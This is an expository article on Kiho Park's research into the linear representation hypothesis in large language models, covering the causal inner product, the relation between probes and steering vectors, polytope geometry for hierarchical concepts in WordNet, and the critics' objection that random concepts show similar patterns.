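# Kiho Park and the linear representation hypothesis in large language models

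## Kiho Park and the hypothesis he set out to define

Kiho Park is a statistician who works on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a large language model represents high-level concepts as directions in its vector spaces. Such concepts include the language of a text, the tense of a verb and the sex of the person a sentence describes. A vector is a list of numbers that can be pictured as an arrow pointing in some direction in a space of thousands of dimensions. Researchers had worked with the idea for about ten years before Park took it up, but they had not settled what it meant. He and his co-authors gave it definitions exact enough to prove theorems about.

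Park began his doctorate in statistics at the University of Chicago in 2021 under Victor Veitch. His dissertation, *The Geometry of Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026), combines three studies. The first, *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023), defined directions for binary concepts, which have two opposite values such as male and female. It also introduced the causal inner product, a measure of angle and length that reflects meaning. The second, *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, a 2025 conference paper by Park, Choe and colleagues, extended the definitions to hierarchies and to categories such as "animal", which have no natural opposite. The third, *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026), addressed steering, which means adding a vector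 to a model's internal state to change what it writes, and proposed a method called dual steering.

Veitch and Yo Joong Choe are co-authors of all three papers. Veitch is an assistant professor at the University of Chicago and also works at Google. Choe was a postdoctoral fellow at Chicago from 2023 to 2025 and is now an assistant professor at the business school INSEAD. Park still gave Chicago as his affiliation on the 2026 paper.

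In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis in Language Models*, the abstract of a December 2023 workshop talk, Park, Choe and Veitch wrote that if the hypothesis were true, one might hope to interpret a model by computing its concept directions and to control it by intervening along them. In the 2026 paper, Park and colleagues still call work on internal representations central to "trustworthy and controllable AI systems", but they concede that methods based on the hypothesis are often brittle and have usually performed worse than fine-tuning, which trains the model further. They take this as a sign that nobody yet understands the linear structure well enough.

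### From context to next word

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of one, though Park treats tokens as whole words for simplicity. Given the text "Long live the", the model computes a single vector, the context vector λ. It also stores a word vector γ for every token in its vocabulary. LLaMA-2, the model in Park's first experiments, has about 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary.

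The model scores "king" as the next word by multiplying λ and γ(king) entry by entry and adding up the products, which gives a single number, λ·γ(king). Softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to each score and dividing by the sum of these exponentials over the whole vocabulary.

P(y | x) = exp(λ(x)·γ(y)) / Σ exp(λ(x)·γ(y′)), with the sum running over all words y′

The formula becomes simpler when only two words are at issue. Divide the probability of "queen" by that of "king" and the denominators cancel. The logarithm of this ratio is the log-odds, or logit:

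log [P(queen) / P(king)] = λ·(γ(queen) − γ(king))

Log-odds of zero mean the two words are equally likely, and positive log-odds mean "queen" is more likely. Unlike a probability, which has to stay between 0 and 1, log-odds can take any value, so a linear function can match them.

Suppose, for example, that λ = (2, 1), γ(king) = (1, 0) and γ(queen) = (1, 1). The scores are 2 for "king" and 3 for "queen", so the log-odds are 1 and "queen" is *e* ≈ 2.7 times as likely as "king", regardless of the other words' scores. The difference between the word vectors is (0, 1), so the relative probability of the two words depends only on the second entry of the context vector. Changing the first entry changes both scores by the same amount.

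The context therefore affects the choice between "king" and "queen" only through the inner product of its embedding with a single vector, γ(queen) − γ(king). The formula doesn't require γ(woman) − γ(man) to point the same way. If the two vectors do point the same way, one direction governs both choices, and it starts to make sense to speak of a direction for sex.

### Three meanings of "linear"

That shared direction between word pairs is the oldest of the three meanings that Park and colleagues found in use. They call it the subspace notion and trace it to 2013 work on word vectors, in which the step from "man" to "woman" was roughly parallel to the step from "king" to "queen". How often such parallels hold depends a good deal on which words are tested. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that GloVe, a set of word vectors from 2014,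 reached 75% accuracy on analogy questions of this kind but fell below 30% on a larger benchmark.

The second meaning is measurement. A researcher collects context vectors, labels each one (as English or French, say), and fits a probe, a linear function that predicts the label from the vector. If the log-odds of French rise linearly along some direction, the concept counts as linear. The choice of concept matters here too. Lee and colleagues cite a model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for black and white stones reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, while probes for "my stone" and "your stone" reached 99%.

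The third sense is intervention, which means adding a steering vector to the model's internal state and looking at the output. If the text switches from English to French and nothing else about it changes, the vector represents the concept in this sense.

Veitch (2023) said in *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?*, a short talk that December, that these three ideas "do not obviously have anything to do with each other". He had set out to learn whether the hypothesis, which he described as "widely believed folk wisdom", was true, but "quickly abandoned" that question and asked what the hypothesis means instead.

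Park has good reasons for his doubt. The word-pair direction is a difference between word vectors, while a steering vector acts on the context vector, which belongs to a separate space. A probe's direction can also mix correlated concepts. Park and colleagues give the example of a corpus whose French texts are disproportionately about men. A probe for French trained on that corpus could give some weight to maleness and still predict the language well.

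A probe that reads a feature perfectly can still be a bad steering vector. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes linear representation, in which each feature contributes its own vector to the model's state, from linear accessibility, in which a probe can recover the feature. Suppose "cat" contributes (1, 0) and "happy" contributes (1, 1). The two vectors are not at right angles, yet the probe (1, −1) reads "cat" perfectly, because its dot product with the "happy" vector is zero, and (0, 1) reads "happy" perfectly for the same reason. Steering with the cat probe means adding (1, −1) to the state, which raises the "cat" reading by 2 but also lowers the "happy" reading by 1. Adding (1, 0) instead would raise "cat" and leave "happy" unchanged.

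### All features or some

The hypothesis is also ambiguous about how many of a network's features it covers. The phrase "linear representation hypothesis" caught on after Elhage and colleagues wrote in 2022 that neural networks represent input features as directions in activation space. Lee and colleagues count 11 new papers using it in 2023, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025. In 2024 Smith separated a strong version, on which all the features a network uses are linear directions, from a weak one, on which some are. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) softens the strong version to "all or the vast majority", so a single counterexample no longer refutes it.

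Two more terms help explain the search for counterexamples. Superposition means storing more features than a space has dimensions. A space of *d* dimensions has room for only *d* directions at exact right angles but many more at nearly right angles, and the overlaps do little harm as long as few features are active at once. A sparse autoencoder is a network meant to separate these overlapping features. It learns to rewrite each internal state as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary, with a penalty for using many. One such dictionary, for Claude 3 Sonnet, contained a vector for the Golden Gate Bridge, and increasing that vector's strength steered the model's text towards the bridge.

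Sparse autoencoders also led to the best-known counterexample to the strong version. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) grouped similar dictionary vectors and found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in calendar order around a circle. A circle needs two dimensions, but so does any pair of unrelated features, so they had to show that the circle could not be split into separate features. They call a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it into two statistically independent parts, as location splits into latitude and longitude, or into parts that are never active together, as with breeds of dog. By their measures, the weekday circle was closer to irreducible than typical groups were. Their intervention experiments indicated that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use the circle to calculate with days.

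In later work, the circle of days looks more like seven separate states than a continuous dial. Engels and colleagues had reported that early hours pull a day's representation towards the day before and late hours towards the day after. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) moved the internal state of Llama-3.1-8B around the circle in equal steps, early in the network. The output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly between days. Clock times shifted a day's representation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Steering along the circle had almost no effect on the hour the model predicted.

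This does not restore the strong version, because seven states around a circle still take up a plane. A defender could reply that each day is a separate feature with its own direction, and the discrete states make that reply more plausible. But neighbouring directions would then be only about 50 degrees apart, far from the near-right angles that superposition assumes. The disagreement is also partly about what "linear" means. Engels and colleagues accept calling the circle linear in the sense that it lies in a low-dimensional flat subspace. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) finds no consensus on whether "linear" means one-dimensional or means that representations add and scale as vectors do. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that there is a family of hypotheses, which differ in which representations they treat as the same.

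Park's work needs only the weak version of the hypothesis. His theorems are about individual concepts and have the form "if this concept has a direction, then the following holds", so a circular concept is outside their scope and does not contradict them. In the 2023 experiments, 26 of 27 concepts showed a common direction. The exception, the relation between a thing and its part, did not undermine the theory. The theorem that unites the three meanings needs more than a handful of linear concepts, because it assumes there are enough to span the space, one for every dimension. That is a substantial assumption, but still much weaker than assuming that all features are linear.

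The weak version, that some features are linear, also has a defect, which Lee and colleagues stress. Hardly any observation could refute it, and success with one concept in one model is no evidence about other concepts or models. Park's definitions partly answer this objection. Once a researcher has chosen a model, a concept and a set of word pairs, they can test whether the differences between the paired words point in the same direction.

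### Veitch's programme

Park needed a definition of "concept" to state such a test, and he took it from earlier work on image generators in Veitch's group. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2023) observed in *Concept Algebra for (Score-Based) Text-Controlled Generative Models* that these systems can combine very different concepts in one picture. They proposed that each concept occupies a subspace of the representation, gave a method for finding the part for a given concept, and edited images from Stable Diffusion by doing algebra on that part.

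The definition comes from causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies what changes when one intervenes. A concept is a hidden variable that the context influences and that in turn influences the next word. After "He is the", the variable for sex is very likely to be male, which makes "king" more likely than "queen". Park specifies a concept by listing counterfactual pairs, which are pairs of words that differ only in that concept. "King" and "queen" form one pair for sex, and the French "roi" and "reine" form another. All four combinations of sex and language exist, so either concept can change while the other stays the same. Park calls such concepts causally separable.

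This lets Park avoid any claim about what goes on inside the network. Veitch said in his talk that concepts need no "ontological status for the model"; they are factors that people can articulate and vary. But Park has to assume that the output word reveals the value of the concept, as "king" reveals male. This assumption works better for sex and language than for honesty, which a single word rarely reveals.

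The talk did not explain why training should produce linear structure. In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024), Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, including Veitch, looked for the answer in the training objective. They built a simplified model of language in which every word corresponds to one combination of yes-or-no concepts. A context determines only some of these concepts. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" establishes that the person is royal but not whether they are male or female.

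Their first theorem concerns contexts that do not determine a concept's value. If the trained model gives the concept the same log-odds in all of these contexts, as it should if the concepts are independent, then γ(queen) − γ(king) and γ(woman) − γ(man) have the same inner product with every one of those context vectors. The two differences must therefore be identical, and so parallel, within the space that the context vectors span. Jiang and colleagues admit that the condition is stringent, and in their simulations linear structure appeared even where there was no reason to expect the condition to hold.

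So they turned to contexts that do determine a concept's value. After a context that establishes the sex as male, "queen" should have a probability of almost zero. Softmax never outputs exactly zero, so training keeps pushing the scores of "king" and "queen" further apart. This amounts to a two-class sorting problem. An earlier result shows that in such problems gradient descent, the standard step-by-step training procedure, converges to the direction that separates the classes by the widest margin. The problem is the same for every word pair that expresses the concept, so every pair ends up with the same direction. Gradient descent also tends to align context vectors with word vectors when the two are trained together.

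On this account, linearity is a by-product of learning to predict the next word, whatever the network's architecture. Simulations and some tests on LLaMA-2 agreed with the theory, but the proofs simplify a great deal. The theorem on gradient descent covers only one part of the training problem, with the context vectors held fixed. The simplified model's vectors come from a table, whereas a real network computes them through many layers. The model also fits weekdays badly, because its basic form has a word for every combination of concepts, and no word means both Monday and Tuesday.

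## Binary concepts: how reading and changing a concept are related

Jiang and colleagues suggest why word pairs that express the same concept might be parallel. In Park's first paper, which appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2024, Park and colleagues assume that such pairs are parallel and work out what follows for probes and steering vectors. They conclude that a concept has one direction among the word vectors, used to read it, and another among the context vectors, used to change it. With the right measure of angle, a researcher can compute the steering direction from the reading direction.

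### Two directions for one concept

Each binary concept in the paper has an order, such as male⇒female, so that its direction has a sign. The word-side direction of a concept W, written γ_W here, comes from counterfactual pairs such as king and queen. It represents W if the difference within every pair that expresses W, such as γ(queen) − γ(king), is a positive multiple of γ_W. The multiple can vary from pair to pair.

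The context-side direction, λ_W, comes from pairs of contexts. "He is the monarch of England, " and "She is the monarch of England, " should lead to different predictions about sex and to the same predictions about every concept that is causally separable from sex. λ_W represents the concept on the context side if the difference between the vectors in each such pair is a positive multiple of λ_W. Park and colleagues admit that context pairs that meet this condition are hard to find in practice.

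Sex and language are causally separable, but English⇒French and English⇒Russian are not, since no word can be French and Russian at once.

Truthfulness does not fit this scheme. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) gives the example of "The earth is flat", which no single token makes untrue. Lee and colleagues add that the Golden Gate Bridge feature does not fit either.

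### The probe and the steering vector

The probe result follows in one line from the log-odds formula, because the difference between the word vectors is by definition some positive number *k* times γ_W:

log [P(queen) / P(king)] = λ·(γ(queen) − γ(king)) = *k* λ·γ_W

The log-odds of "reine" over "roi" follow the same formula with a different *k*, so γ_W works as a probe for every pair that expresses the concept. It doesn't need to be fitted to labelled contexts, which could introduce a correlation between French and maleness.

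For steering, compare two contexts that differ only in W. The log-odds of W are higher in one of them, so the difference between the context vectors has a positive inner product with γ_W. The log-odds of a separable concept Z are equal in both, so the same difference has an inner product of zero with γ_Z. A steering vector therefore has to satisfy two conditions:

λ_W·γ_W > 0 and λ_W·γ_Z = 0 for every separable Z

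Adding *c* times λ_W to any context vector raises the log-odds of W in proportion to *c*, because λ_W·γ_W is positive, and leaves the log-odds of Z unchanged, because λ_W·γ_Z is zero. For example, steering towards "female" raises the probability of "queen" relative to "king" but doesn't change the probability of "roi" relative to "king". The guarantee covers only the ratio of probabilities within a pair, not each word's probability in the whole vocabulary. This limit matters in Park and colleagues' 2026 work on steering.

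The probe depends only on W, while the steering vector must leave every other separable concept unchanged. This difference is also why the "cat" probe in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* reads "cat" perfectly but changes "happy" when used for steering.

### Why ordinary angles carry no guaranteed meaning

The probe would serve as a steering vector if γ_W and γ_Z were at right angles in the Euclidean sense. But whether they are depends on the coordinates in which a model stores its vectors. Multiplying every word vector by any invertible matrix A, and every context vector by the inverse transpose of A, leaves every inner product λ·γ unchanged, so every score and probability stays the same. The training objective depends on the vectors only through these probabilities, so it is the same for both sets of vectors.

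An invented example shows how this changes angles. Let the word-side directions of two separable concepts be W = (1, 0) and Z = (1, 1), which are 45 degrees apart, and let the context vector be (2, 1). Its inner products with W and Z are 2 and 3. If A has the rows (1, −1) and (0, 1), W stays at (1, 0), Z becomes (0, 1) and the context vector becomes (2, 3). The inner products are still 2 and 3, but W and Z are now 90 degrees apart. Measuring the similarity of the two concepts by this angle would therefore give different results for two models that behave identically.

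An invertible linear map keeps parallel vectors parallel, but it can change the angles between other vectors. In *All or None*, Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025) studied how much two models can differ internally when they give the same next-token probabilities. If both use the same number of dimensions and their vectors span the whole space, their representations differ only by an invertible linear map. Under suitable conditions, certain linear properties then hold in all such models or in none. A model's predictions can therefore determine whether a concept has a direction, even though they don't determine the Euclidean angle between two such directions.

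### The causal inner product

Park and colleagues choose a measure of angle by requiring separable concepts to be at right angles. An inner product on word vectors has the form γᵀMγ′, where M is a symmetric matrix that gives every nonzero vector a positive length. They call an inner product causal if γ_WᵀMγ_Z = 0 for every separable pair W and Z.

This requirement also links the two directions. The vector Mγ_W has a positive inner product with γ_W and an inner product of zero with each γ_Z, which are the two conditions on a steering vector. Given enough separable concepts to span the space, only one direction satisfies both conditions, so multiplying the probe γ_W by M gives the steering vector λ_W, up to its length.

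Finding M directly would require reliable directions for thousands of concepts, so Park and colleagues use the vocabulary instead. Knowing that a token drawn at random from the vocabulary is French gives little information about whether it refers to a man or a woman. Formally, λ_W·γ is the amount by which steering towards W raises the score of a word. They assume that the amounts for W and for a separable Z are uncorrelated over words drawn uniformly from the vocabulary. In running text, the two concepts may well be correlated.

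The assumption ties M to the covariance of the word vectors, which anyone with access to the model can compute, but it does not settle M completely. With LLaMA-2's 4,096 dimensions, M has 8,390,656 free entries, and the right angles among a full set of separable concepts fix 8,386,560 of them. That leaves 4,096 numbers, one per dimension, and Park and colleagues say they have no principle for choosing them. By convention they set all of them to 1, which makes M the inverse of the covariance matrix:

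⟨γ, γ′⟩ = γᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ γ′

The convention has little effect on steering. It sets the length assigned to each concept in the full set, and a different choice would keep those concepts at right angles and their steering vectors pointing in the same directions. The angles between other vectors do depend on the convention.

In the invented example, suppose that every word vector is some amount of W plus some amount of Z, and that the two amounts vary independently with variance 1. The covariance matrix has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), and its inverse has the rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2). The Euclidean product of W and Z is 1, but their causal product is 0. Adding W, which is (1, 0), to the context vector raises the log-odds of both concepts by 1 (for word pairs with *k* = 1). Adding the inverse covariance times W, which is (1, −1), raises the log-odds of W by 1 and leaves those of Z unchanged.

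The matrix A from the previous example is a whitening matrix for this covariance, so it turns the covariance of the word vectors into the identity matrix. In the whitened coordinates, W is (1, 0), and the steering vector changes from (1, −1) to (1, 0). The same vector can now be used to read the concept and to change it, and two vectors are at right angles in the ordinary sense exactly when their causal product is zero. The causal product also stays the same under any other invertible change of coordinates, because the covariance changes along with the vectors.

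### What the LLaMA-2 experiments tested

Park and colleagues looked for these patterns in LLaMA-2-7B. Of their 27 concepts, 22 came from a standard set of analogies, four were language pairs, and one was the contrast between common and rare words, such as "bad" and "terrible". Both words of a pair had to be single tokens, so each concept had between 4 pairs (for pronouns and possessives) and 63 (for plurals). "Princess" was excluded because the model splits it into "prin" and "cess". Some tokens are also parts of other words, as the French word "est" is of "estuary", which adds unavoidable noise.

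They first checked whether the differences between the words in a concept's pairs are parallel. For each pair, they estimated the concept's direction from the other pairs and measured how far the left-out difference extended along it. They did the same with 100,000 random word pairs. The counterfactual pairs were clearly better aligned for every concept except thing⇒part, which had 13 pairs such as "bus" and "seats". How often the words occur together may help explain the exception. A 2025 study by Merullo and colleagues, cited by Lee and colleagues, found linear structure for relations whose terms often occur together, such as country and capital, but not for rarer ones, such as company and chief executive.

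Under the causal inner product, most of the 27 directions were nearly at right angles to one another, and the exceptions tended to make sense. The ten verb concepts overlapped with one another, as did the language pairs. Capitalisation overlapped with every language pair except French⇒Spanish, perhaps because French and Spanish have similar rules for capitals, while German capitalises all nouns.

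An appendix complicates this success by showing that Euclidean angles also worked fairly well in LLaMA-2. The causal inner product still did better for some concepts. The common-to-rare direction had large Euclidean products with many concepts from which it is separable, and the causal products were much smaller. English⇒French had a low Euclidean product with French⇒German and French⇒Spanish, with which it shares a language, but a high causal one. The difference was clearer in Gemma-2B, where only the causal angles reflected meaning. Park and colleagues suggest that this is because Gemma uses the same vectors to read words in and to predict them. The appendix on Gemma is therefore better evidence for the causal inner product than the main experiments, which used LLaMA-2, where the correction matters less.

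Park et al. tested reading with the French⇒Spanish direction, computed from 35 word pairs, on 218 French and 214 Spanish passages from Wikipedia. This direction separated the two groups, and the male⇒female direction did not. The test is weaker than it looks. The direction is the average of the word-pair differences, so its inner product with a context vector is, up to scale, the average log-odds of the Spanish words over their French counterparts. Any competent model will assign higher probability to the Spanish words after Spanish text, whether or not the pairs are parallel.

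To test steering, they had ChatGPT-4 write contexts in which the next word should be "king" and kept 15 for which LLaMA-2 ranked "king" first. They then added up to 0.4 times the steering vector Cov(γ)⁻¹γ_W. Steering towards "female" made "queen" more likely relative to "king" but didn't change the ratio of "King" to "king". Steering towards capitals made "King" more likely relative to "king" but didn't change the ratio of "queen" to "king". The French⇒Spanish vector affected neither ratio. For the context "Long live the", the five most likely next tokens changed as follows (the underscore is a token without letters).

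| Rank | No steering | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | king | Queen | queen | queen |
| 2 | King | queen | Queen | Queen |
| 3 | Queen | king | _ | lady |
| 4 | queen | King | lady | woman |
| 5 | _ | _ | king | women |

At 0.4 the list is the same as at 0.3. The target concept clearly changed, and words other than "queen" also changed rank. Capitalisation was not perfectly constant, since "Queen" starts above "queen" and ends below it. Other contexts gave messier results. Steering at 0.2 after "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a" put "her" first. It had ranked fourth before steering, presumably as the beginning of "hereditary", and the female direction seems to have raised it as a pronoun.

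The 15 contexts are weaker evidence than 15 independent tests would be, because adding a vector *v* to any context vector changes the log-odds of "queen" over "king" by the same amount, *v*·(γ(queen) − γ(king)). All 15 therefore had to shift equally from their different starting points. Park and colleagues also checked the assumption that concepts are uncorrelated, and found that it held for sex and language over all 32,000 tokens. But with M set to the inverse covariance, the covariance in that check equals the causal product of the two directions, so it repeats the test of right angles. Most of the evidence thus rests on two facts about LLaMA-2's word vectors: the differences between paired words for one concept are roughly parallel, and separable concepts are nearly at right angles after whitening. Critics have focused on the right angles, arguing that whitening may produce them even between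 random concepts.

### Later tests

Some later work supports the choice of inner product. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) reports that a sparse autoencoder trained on unwhitened word vectors learned features with no coherent meaning.

*When Language Representations Interact* (Marinov, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) repeated the analysis on 28 contrasts between eight Germanic and Romance languages, in Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. Most contrasts had a stable direction, though it was weaker for closely related languages such as Dutch and Swedish. The directions for contrasts with no language in common were mostly near right angles. Whitening can produce near-right angles by itself, so Marinov and colleagues looked at which pairs of directions deviated. The deviations followed linguistic similarity, a pattern that noise is unlikely to produce.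 For instance, the Italian⇒Portuguese direction partly separated French from Spanish text.

These results go beyond Park's theory more than they confirm it. Marinov and colleagues describe French⇒Spanish and Italian⇒Portuguese as separable, but they are not separable under Park's definition, because no word can be French and Italian at once. His theorems therefore do not predict the angle between them. Steering moved the log-odds in the expected direction, but control over the generated text was limited and depended heavily on context and on how words split into tokens.

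Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper*, hoped to use the causal inner product to carry concept directions from one language to another. They aligned the two languages' vectors by a rotation, with and without whitening, in 17 models and four language pairs. As a control, they whitened with a fake covariance matrix that stretched the space by the same amounts but in random directions. Real whitening beat the plain rotation in 50.3% of comparisons and fake whitening in 51.0%. The covariance's particular directions made no measurable difference. But neither version improved on the plain rotation by more than about 0.001 on average, so the task may be insensitive to whitening. Park had not claimed that his inner product would help with this task.

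Another finding in the same study fits Park's formula better. In the four models where Acharya and colleagues examined word pairs, the differences between paired words lay mostly in directions of high variance among word vectors. Concept directions taken from the models' internal states leaned towards directions of low variance, and did so more strongly than random vectors in 13 of 17 models. Multiplying a word-side direction by the inverse covariance would have a similar effect, because it shrinks the high-variance components and enlarges the low-variance ones.

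Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, asked whether the best probe is also the best steering vector in a model's ordinary coordinates. They built a range of directions between a probe corrected for covariance and the plain difference between the average states for, say, true and false answers, then compared how well they steered when each disturbed unrelated text equally. For truthfulness and sentiment in three models, directions nearer the plain difference steered better in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The result supports the distinction between the two directions, but it does not test Park's way of converting one into the other, because Sadeghi and Becker worked in layers before the last, which his theorems do not cover, and used the covariance of internal states rather than of word vectors.

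Yao, Li and Liu state the distinction in its most general form in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. Probes and steering vectors are different kinds of object because a change of coordinates transforms them differently. If it multiplies steering vectors by A, it multiplies probes by the inverse transpose of A. Software stores both as lists of equal length, and researchers routinely compare them by cosine or use one in place of the other. Yao and colleagues prove that in two or more dimensions, the only rule for turning probes into steering vectors that is consistent with all such changes is the one that turns every probe into zero. Any other conversion needs additional structure, such as an inner product.

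The impossibility result from Yao and colleagues doesn't apply to Park's conversion, because it uses the covariance matrix of all the word vectors as well as the probe. Yao and colleagues credit him with stating openly what other studies assume implicitly. His conversion stays consistent when the coordinates change, but another inner product could do the same and still assign different angles. The case for the inverse covariance therefore depends on the assumption about randomly drawn words and on whether the right angles it produces reflect meaning.

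## Categories and hierarchies, and the dispute over random concepts

Park's first definition relies on pairs of words that differ in a single concept, and many concepts have no such pairs. For example, no word differs from "dog" only in not being an animal. "Chair", "rose" and "Tuesday" are not animals, but each also differs from "dog" in many other ways. Categories with more than two values, such as mammal, bird, fish and reptile, don't fit the definition either.

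Park and colleagues took up these concepts in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*. The paper won the best paper award at a 2024 workshop on mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks compute internally. The International Conference on Learning Representations then selected it for an oral presentation in 2025, along with only 1.8% of submissions. Critics raised a serious objection when they found similar patterns in categories they had made up.

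### How a feature gets a length

Park and colleagues treat a concept such as "animal" as a yes-or-no feature of the next word and define it by listing the words that have it. A narrower concept, such as "mammal", is subordinate to "animal" if all its words are on that list. They whiten the vectors, so the same vector can be used to detect a concept and to steer the model towards it.

A vector for "animal" has to make animal words more likely to come next without affecting causally separable concepts. Under the new requirement, it must not affect subordinate concepts either, because a vector that also favoured mammals over birds would represent a mixture of "animal" and "mammal".

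This requirement has a strong consequence. Write g for a whitened word vector. Adding a vector *v* to the context vector changes the log-odds of "dog" over "cat" by *v*·(g(dog) − g(cat)). The choice between dogs and cats is subordinate to "animal", so the change must be zero, and the two words must have the same inner product with *v*. The same argument applies to any two animals and to any two non-animals. Animals need the higher product, since otherwise adding *v* would not make them more likely. Shifting all the word vectors by the same amount changes no probability, so Park and colleagues choose a shift that makes the product zero for non-animals. They then set the length of *v* so that

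*v*·g(y) = ‖*v*‖² for every animal y, and *v*·g(y) = 0 for every other word.

Every animal's word vector then projects onto the tip of *v*. In the first paper a concept had only a direction, and directions without lengths cannot be meaningfully added or subtracted as vectors can.

### Polytopes and right angles

Once "mammal", "bird" and "fish" each have a vector, the category that contains them is the triangle with those three vectors as its corners. A category with more values is a polytope, a flat-sided shape with any number of corners and dimensions. If the model can give the three values any probabilities, the corners of the triangle cannot lie on one line, because then no direction would make "fish" more likely without also changing the ratio of the probabilities of "mammal" and "bird".

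The definition applies to any list of concepts, even an unnatural category like dog, sandwich and running, which Park and colleagues mention. The existence of a polytope is therefore not evidence about a model. Experiments can instead test the prediction that the words gather at the polytope's corners.

The theorem on hierarchies concerns the step from "animal" to "mammal", the vector *v*(mammal) − *v*(animal). This step has an inner product of zero with every non-animal and separates mammals from the other animals. It therefore represents a choice among animals, which the animal vector must leave unchanged. In whitened coordinates, that puts the two at right angles:

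*v*(animal)·(*v*(mammal) − *v*(animal)) = 0

Suppose, for example, that "animal" is (2, 0, 0), "mammal" is (2, 1, 0) and "bird" is (2, 0, 1). The step from animal to mammal is (0, 1, 0) and the step from mammal to bird is (0, −1, 1). Both steps are perpendicular to the animal vector. The mammal vector is not, because it includes the animal vector. The bird vector includes it too, so "mammal" and "bird" have a cosine of 0.8. The theorem also implies that successive steps are perpendicular, so the step from organism to animal is perpendicular to the step from animal to mammal.

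### Tests on WordNet

Park and colleagues took their hierarchy from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning and links the groups by relations such as "a dog is a mammal". They estimated vectors for 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts in Gemma-2B, and repeated the noun analysis in LLaMA-3-8B.

To estimate a concept's vector, Park and coauthors average the whitened vectors of its words, giving less weight to directions in which those words vary. They then set the vector's length so that the average of the word vectors projects onto its tip. The plain average also points in roughly the right direction, but individual words scatter more widely around its tip.

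Park and colleagues fitted each concept's vector to 70% of its words and tested it on the rest. The held-out words mostly projected close to the tip of the concept's vector, and random words projected close to zero. When they shuffled the word vectors among the words, the held-out words also projected close to zero. This is good evidence that the words of a WordNet concept share a component that a random list of words lacks.

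To test steering, they added the vector for a broad contrast, such as plant⇒animal, and measured the change in log-odds for word pairs from that contrast and from a narrower contrast below it in the hierarchy. The table gives the mean change and the standard deviation across pairs.

| Contrast steered | Change in its own pairs | Contrast below it | Change in those pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| plant⇒animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | mammal⇒reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
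| fluid⇒solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | crystal⇒food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
| scientist⇒contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | athlete⇒player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

Steering hardly changes the narrower contrasts on average, but under the theory it should not change them for any pair. With a standard deviation of 1.22, steering from plants to animals commonly raises or lowers the odds of a particular mammal relative to a particular reptile by a factor of three or more. Park and colleagues also computed these vectors from all of a concept's words, so the table includes no test on new words.

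The right angles appeared across the noun hierarchy, with cosines near zero between a parent's vector and the step from parent to child. They also appeared for verbs and in LLaMA-3. In Gemma, they disappeared when Park and colleagues centred the word vectors without whitening them. The result therefore depends on the causal inner product, which made whitening an obvious possible cause of the right angles.

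### The objection from random concepts

In 2024 Golechha, Nandi and colleagues ran Park's code on categories for which they did not expect this geometry. One set consisted of emotion words grouped under joy, sadness, anger, fear, surprise and disgust, and another of five nonsense groups, one containing "toaster", "penguin" and "submarine". In their plots, words for joy lay at right angles to sadness, although they expected opposites to point in opposite directions. The nonsense groups formed polytopes much like those of the animals. Random word vectors from an untrained model produced similar plots.

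They blamed high dimensionality and whitening. The cosine between two random directions in *n* dimensions is typically about 1/√*n*, which is 0.02 for Gemma's 2,048 dimensions, so almost any two random directions are nearly perpendicular. Whitening pushes word vectors further apart, and could make them all exactly perpendicular if there were at least as many dimensions as words. A random vector also almost never falls inside the polytope formed by a few others, so any small set of concepts will look like the corners of a polytope.

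Their argument is clearest in a vocabulary of six tokens, *a* to *f*, whose vectors have length 1 and are all at right angles. Invent a category that contains *a*, *b* and *c*, and make *a* alone a subcategory. The mean *m* = (*a* + *b* + *c*)/3 represents the category exactly as Park's theory requires. Its inner product with each of the three tokens is 1/3, which is also its squared length, and its product with *d*, *e* and *f* is zero. The right angle follows:

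*m*·(*a* − *m*) = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0

The critics' own version used the sum *a* + *b* + *c* instead of the mean. Its product with the step to *a* is 1 − 3 = −2, so the example fails as printed. Using the mean fixes this, and the argument then works for any possible hierarchy over the six tokens. Gemma has about 256,000 tokens and only 2,048 dimensions, so its word vectors cannot all be perpendicular, but the same result could still hold approximately.

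### Park's reply

Park conceded that the original experiments lacked sufficient baselines, but he disputed the emotion example because the critics had estimated vectors for sadness and for all emotions but none for joy. When he estimated both sadness and joy from their word lists, the cosine between them was 0.2246, about ten times what is typical of random directions. The critics had expected a negative cosine, but Park's theory predicts a positive one because sadness and joy are both emotions and should share the emotion component, as mammals and birds share "animal".

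To address the nonsense categories, Park and colleagues added controls to the paper. One replaced each concept's parent with a randomly chosen concept. The cosines were then far from zero, which the team took as a sign that high dimension alone does not produce the right angles.

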